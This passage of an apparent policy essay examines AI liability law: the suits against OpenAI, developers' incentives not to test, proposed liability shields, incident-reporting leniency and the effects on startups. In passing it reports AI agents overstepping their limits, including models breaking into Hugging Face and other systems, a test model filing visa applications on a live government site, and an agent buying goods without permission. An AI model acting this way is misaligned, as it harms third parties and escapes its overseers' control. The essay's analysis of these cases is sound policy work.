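The Canadian case suggests more clearly that something other than lawsuits prompted the changes. In June 2025 OpenAI's scanning systems detected an account that appeared to involve violence, and the company banned it without telling the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban on 21 February. Five days later OpenAI said it had made changes that would have sent the messages to the police, and promised to do more to satisfy the federal government, according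 to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the parents of a wounded girl sued on 9 March. OpenAI surely expected to be sued, but the government was making the demands at the time.

These pressures are also hard to separate because lawsuits add to the others. Reporters got the chat logs from the complaints, and Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025. Even if a company changed its product because of a new law or a newspaper story, a lawsuit may have helped produce that law or story.

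According to Bloomberg Law, the complaint in the Raine suit alleges that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This would fit the theory that companies do more to prevent harms for which they expect to be held liable. Copyright owners have well-established claims and can collect large damages fixed by statute, while in 2025 nobody knew whether a chatbot maker would have to pay for a suicide. However, the comparison comes from OpenAI's opponents, and a song lyric is easier to recognise than a person in crisis, which could also explain the difference.

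A court can also order a change directly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, and the judge ordered it to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The family of the girl wounded in Tumbler Ridge wants a broader order requiring OpenAI to ban anyone whose account it had closed for violent misuse, Newsday reports. That order would affect every user, regardless of the damages OpenAI expected to pay.

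### Safety work as evidence

Lawsuits also give developers a reason not to look for hazards, because plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents and use them as evidence. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) warns that even defendants who win may first face extensive demands for records of their design decisions, tests and risk assessments. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* uses OpenAI's monitoring against it, alleging that the company's systems tracked Adam's decline but never stopped it.

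A developer's liability can depend heavily on what it knew, as two sets of shooting cases against OpenAI show. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is much harder for OpenAI to claim that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because it had found the shooter's account. New suits allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the authorities and that public relations officials overruled the team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If those allegations are true, OpenAI deserves the trouble they cause. But another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is legally safer to scan fewer accounts, or to keep such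 recommendations out of writing.

An example shows when a developer would rather not know whether its product has a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has a flaw that will cause $100 million of harm. A test that reveals the flaw costs $2 million, and fixing the flaw costs another $20 million. Testing for the flaw and fixing it if it exists therefore costs $4 million on average and prevents $10 million of expected harm.

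Under strict liability with full damages, the developer runs the test. Under negligence, suppose the victims of an untested chatbot have only a 30% chance of proving carelessness. A developer that skips the test then pays $3 million in damages on average, which is less than the test costs, so it doesn't run the test. It would do so if the victims' chance rose above 40%, so courts could solve much of this problem by treating a failure to test as careless.

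This solution works less well if nobody knows how to fix the flaw. A developer that finds the flaw and releases the chatbot anyway has created proof that it knew, and may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. If it intends to release the chatbot whatever the test finds, it is better off not testing. Frontier developers often face this situation because many of the flaws they find in their models have no reliable fix. Strict liability weakens the incentive not to test because the developer pays compensation whether or not it knew about the flaw, but punitive damages still depend on knowledge.

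In a well-documented case from another industry, General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars whose ignition switches could cut the engine and disable the airbags, a defect linked to at least 124 deaths. A 2008 company presentation had told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports. Investigators hired by GM later found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Bad management explains much of the delay, but a danger is also less likely to be fixed when employees avoid describing it.

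A more hopeful example comes from the University of Michigan's hospitals, which began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. The rate of new lawsuits against them fell by about two-thirds. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but the example shows that admitting mistakes need not cause a surge in lawsuits. However, a hospital usually admits one error to one patient, while an AI developer's admission about a model may help thousands of people sue.

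The law partly protects companies that make a product safer after an accident. In federal court, a plaintiff generally cannot use the later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or its maker negligent. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its supreme court decided in 1974 that the rule does not cover strict product liability. If the San Francisco court finds that ChatGPT is a product, the families may be able to show jurors the parental controls that OpenAI added after Adam's death. Neither rule excludes tests that a company ran before the accident.

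### Disclosure after the Hugging Face break-in

The incidents of 2026 are an early test of whether developers will admit to problems. OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its own models. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about two of them, which the victims had not noticed, so the threat of liability does not suppress all disclosure. But outsiders cannot count the incidents that developers never report, and these disclosures came before anyone had seen what consequences they might have for the companies.

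*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 and that their complaints cite its admissions about Hugging Face. The next developer that considers publishing an account of a rogue agent will know that state attorneys general may quote it. A fall in the number of reports could also mean that there were fewer incidents, so shorter and vaguer reports would be a clearer sign that lawyers were limiting what developers disclose. Governments might prevent this by offering some leniency in exchange for candour.

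The states' main claim is that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful. They cite, among other things, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which is the closest any of the suits comes to addressing safety spending itself. If the claim succeeds, OpenAI could avoid similar claims by keeping such promises or by no longer making them, which would cost less. If it stopped making them, the public would lose one of the few commitments it can hold a developer to.

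Liability can even penalise caution. In September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their models (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). No court has certified the case as a class action, and antitrust law does not stop a company from delaying a model on its own. But the suit shows why a developer might avoid discussing a delay with its competitors, even when the delay would make all of them safer.

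### Deaths today and catastrophes later

In most of the injury suits, a lawyer can identify the victim within months, and a chat log records what the product told that person. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The activist Robby Starbuck can likewise point to the false accusations that Google's Bard chatbot allegedly made against him, and a Delaware judge let his defamation claims proceed in July 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). Families still have to prove that the chatbot caused a death, which is especially difficult after a suicide. But such claims are common enough for developers to learn from, and developers can usually afford to pay them.

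No court has heard a claim over an AI catastrophe, because none has happened, but developers already spend money on preventing one. Anthropic published its policy for testing models for catastrophic risks in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. Both did so before Garcia sued, so injury suits cannot explain why that work began. The developers may have feared having to pay damages in the future, but their founders had also said they worried about AI, and the companies wanted to influence regulation.

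More injury suits might draw money away from work on risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI faces thirty-three suits over conversations with vulnerable users, which give it a strong reason to assign its next safety researcher to crisis responses rather than biological weapons. Some spending helps with both, since a system that scans chats for violent plans can also look for attempts to make a pathogen. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their safety spending.

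Iowa's complaint comes closest to bridging this gap. Bernard and Hendrix report that it includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A court could therefore have to examine the kind of work that might cause a catastrophe. If Iowa wins, OpenAI might isolate its test environments more carefully, which would reduce the danger. But it might also run fewer tests of what its most capable agents can do, and so know less about them when it releases them.

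## Can protection from lawsuits be exchanged for safety duties?

Fear of lawsuits can make a developer more careful, but it can also lead the developer to test less and keep quiet about what it finds. One proposed solution is to protect developers from some claims if they meet a stated safety duty. Haykel (2025) calls such immunity a "carrot" in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. The main argument for it is that a company with less to fear from the courts can be more open about its practices, so that problems are discovered before anyone gets hurt. Vaccine makers already receive similar protection in exchange for obtaining FDA approval, but most of the duties proposed for AI developers are much less demanding.

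### When the bargain works

In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, the best choice for society was the $120 million safety programme. Suppose a law removes all of the developer's liability if it carries out that programme, and an inspector can tell whether it has. The developer still carries out the programme, but the developer's expected cost falls from $140 million to $120 million because it no longer expects to pay $20 million in damages.

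Now suppose the law requires only a published safety report. The developer's cheapest choice is to write the report and buy no safeguards. A disaster becomes ten times as likely, and the total cost to society rises from $140 million to $200 million.

As with the FDA and vaccines, lifting liability lowers costs without lowering safety only if the duty requires at least as much safety spending as liability alone would produce. This condition is easier to meet because the comparison is with liability as it works in practice, where victims may not recover all their losses. If they recover only 60%, the developer spends $50 million under liability alone, so a duty to run the $120 million programme would make the public safer.

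But that developer would refuse the bargain if it had a choice, because the programme would cost it $120 million, while its safety spending and expected damages now come to $110 million. It would join only if the protection also saved it more than $10 million in legal fees, or if a safety certificate brought in customers. A voluntary scheme therefore depends on strong liability for the companies that stay out. If a government weakened liability for everyone, companies would have little reason to join.

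Negligence law already offers a similar exchange, since a company that took reasonable care owes no damages. A liability shield improves on this mainly by letting developers know before release what counts as reasonable care, which they might otherwise learn from a jury years later.

### Five designs

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers who opt in. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, also relied on private certifiers. In Illinois, SB 3444 would shield developers that publish safety documents, and OpenAI supports it, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). The Price-Anderson Act has limited the nuclear industry's liability since 1957. The newest version of this exchange comes from the White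 House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created in September 2026.

| Design | Duty | Who checks | Protection | Payment to victims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Meet a certifier's safety and security standards | Private certifiers, which a government commission licenses | No tort claims over misuse by others, with exceptions | None from the scheme | Proposal |
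| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a summary of the results | Nobody, unless the developer chooses the federal or EU route | No liability for very large harms, unless intentional or reckless | None | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Get a certificate | Private bodies chosen by the attorney general | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Damages if the victim overcomes the presumption | Did not become law in 2025 |
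| Price-Anderson Act | Hold a federal licence, buy insurance and join a shared pool | Nuclear Regulatory Commission and insurers | Liability capped at about $16 billion per accident | Insurance, then the pool | In force until 2065 |
| White House guidance | Report security incidents | Federal agencies | Limits on regulatory penalties | None | Advice to agencies, November 2026 |

### Which lawsuits each design would stop

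Ball's shield covers only harm from other people's misuse of a model. Ball argues that AI is becoming a platform like the telephone network, and that nobody can sue the phone company when a fraudster makes a call. Ball also argues that, without protection, victims will sue whoever has the most money. The example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that ran partly on one of Anthropic's models. If a business used Manus carelessly and hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had little to do with the accident.

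The comparison with telephones is weakened by the fact that a phone company does not listen to calls, while an AI developer can scan requests and refuse the dangerous ones. Ball even lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. A lawsuit will not deter someone who wants to build a biological weapon, so the developer may be the only party whose behaviour the law can change. In such cases, shielding the developer from lawsuits leaves only the certifier's standards to make it guard against misuse.

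Ball would leave developers liable for what their models do on their own, such as escaping from a test and defrauding strangers. OpenAI would therefore get no protection over the Hugging Face break-in. In the earlier hotel example, the outcome would depend on what the travel agency's employee asked the agent to do. If the employee told it to hack the booking system, the hotel could not sue the developer. If the employee only asked for a room, nobody misused the agent, so the hotel could still sue. If the employee told it to get the room "whatever it takes," there would be a long dispute over whether that counted as misuse.

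Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, instead bases protection on the size of the harm. It protects developers only from claims over "critical harms", which must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

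Under this rule, a careless developer would owe damages for a $900 million accident and nothing for a $1.1 billion one. One defense is that no company could insure against or survive the biggest claims. But the developer would have less to lose from the disasters that most need preventing, and no financial reason to stop an accident from growing once it had passed $1 billion. Ball suggests the reverse as a fallback, which is much better for deterrence. Developers would get full protection for smaller harms, perhaps those under $500 million of property damage, and a weaker presumption or no protection above that.

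SB 813 would have limited victims' lawsuits less than the full shield would. Under the version legislators debated in 2025, certified developers would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, but a victim with good evidence could still have defeated that presumption. Ball considers a similar presumption as an alternative, but expects that some developers would then not bother to join.

### When developers write their own standard

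Critics of SB 3444 object that publishing a report is not a safety standard. The bill also requires the developer to have followed its protocol before releasing the model, but the developer writes that protocol. The protocol must summarise the developer's tests, the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, and "potential actions the developer may take" if a model crosses one. The bill does not require the tests to be adequate, or the developer to hold back a model that fails them. A developer could write a protocol around the $50 million of testing in the example, follow it exactly, and owe nothing for the $10 billion disaster.

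The developer must also disclose whether it will use outside testers, but it does not have to use any. It can redact trade secrets and proprietary information. It can skip the documents if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

Supporters can reply that the shield excludes recklessness, so a developer that released a model knowing it could help someone make a weapon could still be liable. This exclusion limits the shield, but it protects the public only from the worst conduct. It also gives developers another reason not to test for dangers, because the results could later be used to show recklessness.

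A better reply is that the bill offers two routes that involve an outside checker. A developer that has a similar protocol can qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements in the EU's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The European route is stronger because the European Commission can fine companies that break the Act. Under the federal route, the developer must agree to let the agency test its models, but the models don't have to pass. Developers can avoid both routes by publishing their own documents.

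Fortune (2026) reported in April that experts thought the bill weak and unlikely to pass. The Illinois Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times before sending it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which would require a public safety plan and make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

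Illinois legislators have also worked on a bill that would require audits without offering a shield in exchange. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would need a third-party audit every year from 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The bill still needed the governor's signature when McDermott described it. It would create no new right to sue, but victims would presumably keep the tort claims they already have.

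A government could simply impose safety duties instead of granting immunity in exchange for them. Ball argues that a single regulator would be too slow and rigid for such a fast-moving technology, and that a voluntary system has to compete with ordinary liability. These are decent reasons to use private certifiers but weaker reasons to grant immunity, because a legislature could require every frontier developer to hire a certifier without changing tort law.

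### Certifiers that need clients

Ball wants several certifiers to compete, so that their rules do not become needlessly complicated and expensive. Developers could, however, choose the most lenient one. The proposal guards against this mainly with a collective penalty. If a certifier ignores its clients' failings, the government commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection at once. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits.

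Revoking a certifier's licence may be too severe a penalty to use. If one certifier served most of the large developers, companies that had done nothing wrong would lose their protection from lawsuits, and the commission would face great pressure not to act. Ball accepts that the penalty is blunt and intends it only for serious misconduct.

Catastrophes are also too rare to show which certifiers are lax. Ball suggests that legislators could eventually judge certifiers by the number of incidents their clients cause, which should work for fraud or minor hacking. But suppose a certifier lets clients release models that each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, ten times the risk under the full safeguards. After ten releases, there is still an 82% chance that no disaster has happened and the certifier's record looks perfect. The commission would therefore have to inspect the certifiers' work,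 which requires expertise that Ball doubts a government regulator can keep up to date.

Evidence from pollution control suggests that certifiers' honesty depends heavily on how they are paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. They reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

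A commission could assign certifiers to AI developers in the same way. Ball's proposal has other protections against bias, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry, but these do not address a certifier's dependence on fees. Random assignment would, but it would also remove much of the competition that Ball values. It would work less well than in Gujarat, because an inspector can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is.

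Federal policy may be moving toward a less independent body. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the task force's chair, may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. A single organisation would have no rivals to compete with by offering weaker standards, but the companies it supervised would run it.

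### Who pays the victims

Ball criticises tort law because only about half of the money goes to victims, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration. In the vaccine compensation programme, about 85% goes to victims. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but the outline of Ball's proposal does not include one, and neither does SB 3444. Under Ball's plan, victims could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person might be a criminal who cannot be found or has no money. They could also sue a developer for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, but not for an ordinary mistake.

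Many AI accidents could involve only ordinary mistakes. Haykel describes how Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard against unapproved purchases. Haykel concludes that agents may do harm even without gross negligence. If a legislature extended Ball's shield from misuse to accidents like this, most victims would get no compensation.

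The Price-Anderson Act limits the nuclear industry's liability but requires it to fund compensation for victims. The operator of a large nuclear reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if damages exceed that limit. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

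Safety in this system comes mostly from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses each reactor and stations its own inspectors at the plants. Insurers also inspect the plants. The Act has also had little testing. Insurers paid about $71 million in compensation and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the operators have never had to use the shared pool.

Frontier AI has too few companies for these figures to work. Daws counts six frontier developers in the White House's voluntary safety accord. Six contributions of $158 million plus $500 million of insurance would give victims less than $1.5 billion. Covering the $10 billion disaster would take about $1.6 billion from each developer on top of the insurance, which some might not have.

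A law could also combine the safety duty with a risk-based fee like the one Trout proposed. In the example, the full safeguards leave $20 million of expected harm per release. If the developer paid that amount into a fund, its total cost would return to $140 million, the same as under strict liability, and victims would get paid without a lawsuit. The fee would also discourage releases whose benefits did not justify the remaining risk. But the fund would need 500 such payments to cover one disaster, so the government would have to guarantee it from the start. Each model's risk would also be hard to price, as in Trout's plan.

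### Leniency for companies that report incidents

The White House has applied the idea of a bargain to disclosure. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

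On 12 November, the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents, according to an anonymous official quoted in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The reasoning was that the old standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes the advice as a request not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

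The official version is narrower. In a statement in the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026), a Trump administration spokesperson mentioned freedom from "fear of legal consequences" only for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. These companies are more likely to be harmed by a rogue model than to have made it. Neither account refers to a published text, so it is unclear who would get the leniency and what they would have to report.

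In either version, the guidance concerns penalties from federal agencies. It cannot stop Hugging Face or the hotel from suing, and it does not bind the state attorneys general who are already suing OpenAI. The White House has addressed private lawsuits separately. In March 2026 it asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that by October the White House was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

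Private claims could defeat the purpose of the guidance. Suppose a model does $40 million of damage to a business that has not noticed, and the regulator would fine the developer $30 million if it learned of the incident. Reporting it would cost the developer $70 million. If there is a 20% chance that someone will find out anyway, staying silent would cost $14 million on average. Even if the regulator waives the fine for companies that report, the developer would still owe the business $40 million, so it stays silent. The regulator would have to fine a company more than $160 million for hiding the incident to make reporting the less expensive choice. October's threat and November's leniency could therefore work well together, but only if the threat specified a very large penalty.

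American pilots have had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. The FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to a confidential NASA system within ten days, but accidents and crimes are not covered. A similar rule for AI could waive penalties for a developer that reports a near miss in a test, while keeping normal penalties for a break-in that did damage.

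The duty to report is currently too loose for the government to know what it would get in return for leniency. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of designing a federal reporting process, was still working on it in November. At the end of that month, companies could still decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

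## Would liability keep AI startups out?

Liability would probably keep some startups out of AI, especially those that sell medical or legal advice and those that build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many people in the technology industry argue that it would leave AI to a few large companies, because a startup cannot pay lawyers for years and still release new models, as OpenAI can. There is little evidence that this is true of AI startups in general. The best studies of legal risk and new technology companies concern copyright and privacy, which differ in important ways from liability for harm.

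### The case for protecting startups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes the argument most fully in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. It first objects to rules about how companies build AI, such as compulsory audits and impact assessments. These take a larger share of a startup's money and staff time than of a large company's, and a16z doubts that they prevent much harm. It says the government should stop fraud by prosecuting fraudsters, not by making every toolmaker predict how they might use its tool.

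This is an argument for liability and against regulation, but there is disagreement over who should be liable. a16z wants courts to presume that the user is responsible for what an AI system produces on request, unless the developer is clearly at fault, for instance because it designed the product to break the law. If victims could regularly make developers pay for users' misuse, a16z expects that only the richest companies would enter the market, and that they would remove useful features and restrict who could use their products. It calls this outcome a "liability cartel".

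a16z has an obvious interest, since it makes its money by investing in startups. It led the $150 million funding round that valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. But it does not ask for complete immunity. It would consider limits on damages and a deadline for claims, modelled on the vaccine programme and the 1994 aviation Act. The aviation Act is a strange model for helping newcomers, because its benefits went mainly to long-established manufacturers.

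In February 2025, Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional that many of America's most innovative industries developed with limits on their liability, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile-phone towers and social media. The most important example is software, which companies have sold "as is" under contracts that disclaim all responsibility. People harmed by it have rarely managed to sue. Ball warns that tort liability could bring the industry's growth to "a dramatic halt".

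The examples show that industries can innovate under limited liability, but not that they needed it to. Cars, medicines and computer chips also developed quickly, mostly under ordinary liability. Some of the protections are also narrower than the word "waiver" suggests. American rocket companies must carry insurance against injuring people on the ground, and the government offers to pay only for claims above the insured amount, up to a limit.

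A reader who replied to Ball's essay pointed out a more serious gap, which is that a contract with customers does not bind an injured stranger. If a careless developer does not pay for the stranger's loss, the stranger has to, despite having been much less able to prevent it. Ball is unsure how much longer the old arrangement should last for AI.

Northwestern law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, argues that courts see the people an AI system harms more easily than the people it helps. This is a reason to worry about strict liability for companies of any size, but it doesn't show that startups would suffer more than their larger competitors.

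### What startups said about SB 1047

The most prominent fight over this question was about California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training. Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, write a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

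More than a hundred startups signed a letter that Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, organised against the bill. They argued that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, and that those who misuse it should take the blame. They also feared that the shutdown requirement would end the release of open-weight models, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

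Hardly any of these startups would ever have spent $100 million on training a model. Legislators also met some of the objections before the final vote by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled and excluding companies that spent less than $10 million on adapting someone else's model. The startups' best remaining argument was that the bill might make the large developers they relied on more cautious.

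The veto does not show that the startups were right. Newsom's main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The strength of the opposition is also a poor measure of what the bill would have cost. Ball noted a few months later that much broader negligence bills were advancing in the states without a similar outcry, and that some technology companies supported them.

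### Being sued while small

A startup with few assets has less to lose from a large damages award than a rich competitor, but it has to pay its own lawyers even if it wins. Suppose defending a suit costs $2 million and one user in a million sues each year. A startup with 100,000 users has about a 10% chance of being sued each year, so its average cost is $200,000 a year, or $2 per user. A developer with a billion users faces a thousand suits a year, which cost $2 billion, also $2 per user.

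The startup faces much more risk, even though the average burden is the same. A large developer can budget for its thousand suits, and it can reuse the same experts and arguments in many of them, which makes each suit cheaper. A startup with $1 million in the bank cannot survive a single suit. Insurance would solve most of this problem by turning a 10% chance of ruin into a yearly premium of perhaps $250,000. But this works only if an insurer will sell the cover, and insurers have been adding AI exclusions to their policies.

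Some of a16z's proposals would address this directly, by having courts dismiss weak claims early and making people who bring frivolous suits pay the other side's costs. The law that protected suppliers of implant materials shows that early dismissal can work. These changes would help startups without taking much away from people with good claims. But a16z also suggests leaving claims over AI development to state and federal officials, which would take away the right of people such as the hotel owner to sue on their own.

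a16z also wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. Under the alternative, joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the companies responsible. A startup that was 10% at fault for a $5 million loss might then have to pay all of it. In practice, the victim would normally pursue the richer frontier developer. The danger to the startup is greatest if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts.

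Some of the startups that direct liability drove out might not be worth keeping, like many of the oil producers that left when Texas required bonds. But careful companies also have to pay to defend themselves, even when they win, so lawsuits separate good companies from bad ones less precisely than the bonds did.

### Who bears the liability now

Most AI startups buy access to a frontier model and build a product on it rather than train their own, so a developer's liability could affect them through its prices and terms. a16z fears that liability would worsen both. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) that developers already routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

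The institute's model bill would classify frontier models as products and void contract terms that shift a frontier developer's liability to others. Suppose a startup's tutoring app causes $5 million of harm, mostly because of a flaw in the model. The startup would owe the full $5 million if its contract made it responsible for everything, but only $1 million if the developer had to bear 80% of the loss.

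The developer would try to recover its costs by charging more, but the increase could be small. In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, full liability and the best safeguards together cost the developer $140 million. If the model brings in $10 billion of revenue, the developer would need to raise prices by 1.4% to recover that sum. A startup that spends 30% of its revenue on access to the model would pay an extra 0.4% of its revenue. Most startups should prefer paying that to risking a claim that could bankrupt them.

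This reply to a16z is strong for startups in low-risk businesses. According to Ball, cloud companies routinely promise to cover their customers' losses in such cases, and an AI company could offer a florist much better terms than a hospital. But a developer might refuse to serve a startup that sells medical advice if it could not pass the liability back by contract, as DuPont did with implant makers.

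The model bill would also protect startups less than its promoters suggest. According to their summary, liability falls only on frontier developers and not on startups, but deployers can be jointly and severally liable. A startup that put a frontier model into its own product would be a deployer, so it could owe a victim the full damages and then have to recover the developer's share from the developer.

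### The loss of open-weight models

Startups can run and adapt open-weight models without paying the developer for each use, which helps them compete. Character.AI, for example, cut its costs by adapting open-weight models instead of training its own. Liability could discourage developers from releasing these models. Developers earn little or nothing from each copy, and they cannot pass on expected damages in the price of a model they give away. They also cannot see how people use the model or withdraw it if something goes wrong.

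This is the most convincing of the indirect arguments, because the same legal risk can be much larger relative to revenue for a free model than for a paid one. a16z would presume that users are responsible for what they do with a model. That would keep more open-weight models available, but it would also remove much of the developer's reason to consider, before release, what people could do with a model it can never recall. This tradeoff seems sensible for a model that summarises documents, but much less so for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

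American liability also would not stop foreign releases. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish capable open-weight models, and American victims would find it hard to collect damages from them. Startups might switch to these models, but they could then inherit the liability. Under the AI LEAD Act, for instance, a startup that deployed a model would be liable in the developer's place if American courts could not reach the developer, even if the startup had no part in training the model.

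### Investors and a ruling on copyright

The risk of lawsuits might deter venture capitalists from funding AI startups long before anyone sues. The best evidence that legal risk affects these investors comes from cloud computing. Investors feared that film studios and record companies would sue any startup that stored its customers' films or music. Then, in August 2008, a federal appeals court ruled that the television company Cablevision could let customers record programmes on its servers without infringing copyright.

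Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, studied venture investment in 243 cloud companies from 1995 to 2010. They compared how the share of information technology venture investment going to cloud companies changed in the United States and the European Union after the ruling. They concluded that the decision, together with French and German rulings against similar services, added between $728 million and $1.3 billion to American cloud investment over two and a half years.

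The raw figures suggest a smaller effect. Average quarterly investment rose by 41% in the United States, from $131.0 million to $184.7 million, and by 27% in the EU, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million. If American investment had also grown by 27%, it would have been about $180 million lower over the whole period. The entire American increase was only about $540 million, so the published estimate implies that American investment would have fallen without the rulings. That is possible, because the financial crisis happened at the same time, but the estimate then depends heavily on a European market so small that one or two deals could change the average.

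The separate results for France and Germany are weaker still. Neither country had any recorded venture investment in cloud companies in the years just before its courts ruled, so recorded investment could not have fallen. Both fell behind only because investment grew faster elsewhere in Europe. A trade association for technology companies also helped pay for the study.

It is reasonable to believe that lower legal risk attracted investment, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Share prices give some independent support. After the Cablevision ruling, 25 listed companies with cloud businesses gained 1.2–1.4% more than the market in two days.

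The lesson for AI is limited because copyright law can make a whole business unlawful. When a Paris court ruled against Wizzgo, an online recording service, the company and its French competitors shut down. A company that owes damages for an accident can usually pay them, fix the product and carry on. Copyright owners also pursued investors personally. Backers of the music-sharing service Napster settled with record companies for more than $100 million, by one estimate. People who invest in an AI startup normally risk only the money they put in, so a suit over an accident should frighten them less.

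### What Europe's privacy law did to startups

Opponents of liability also cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. It estimates that the law reduced the number of weekly deals in the EU by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%.

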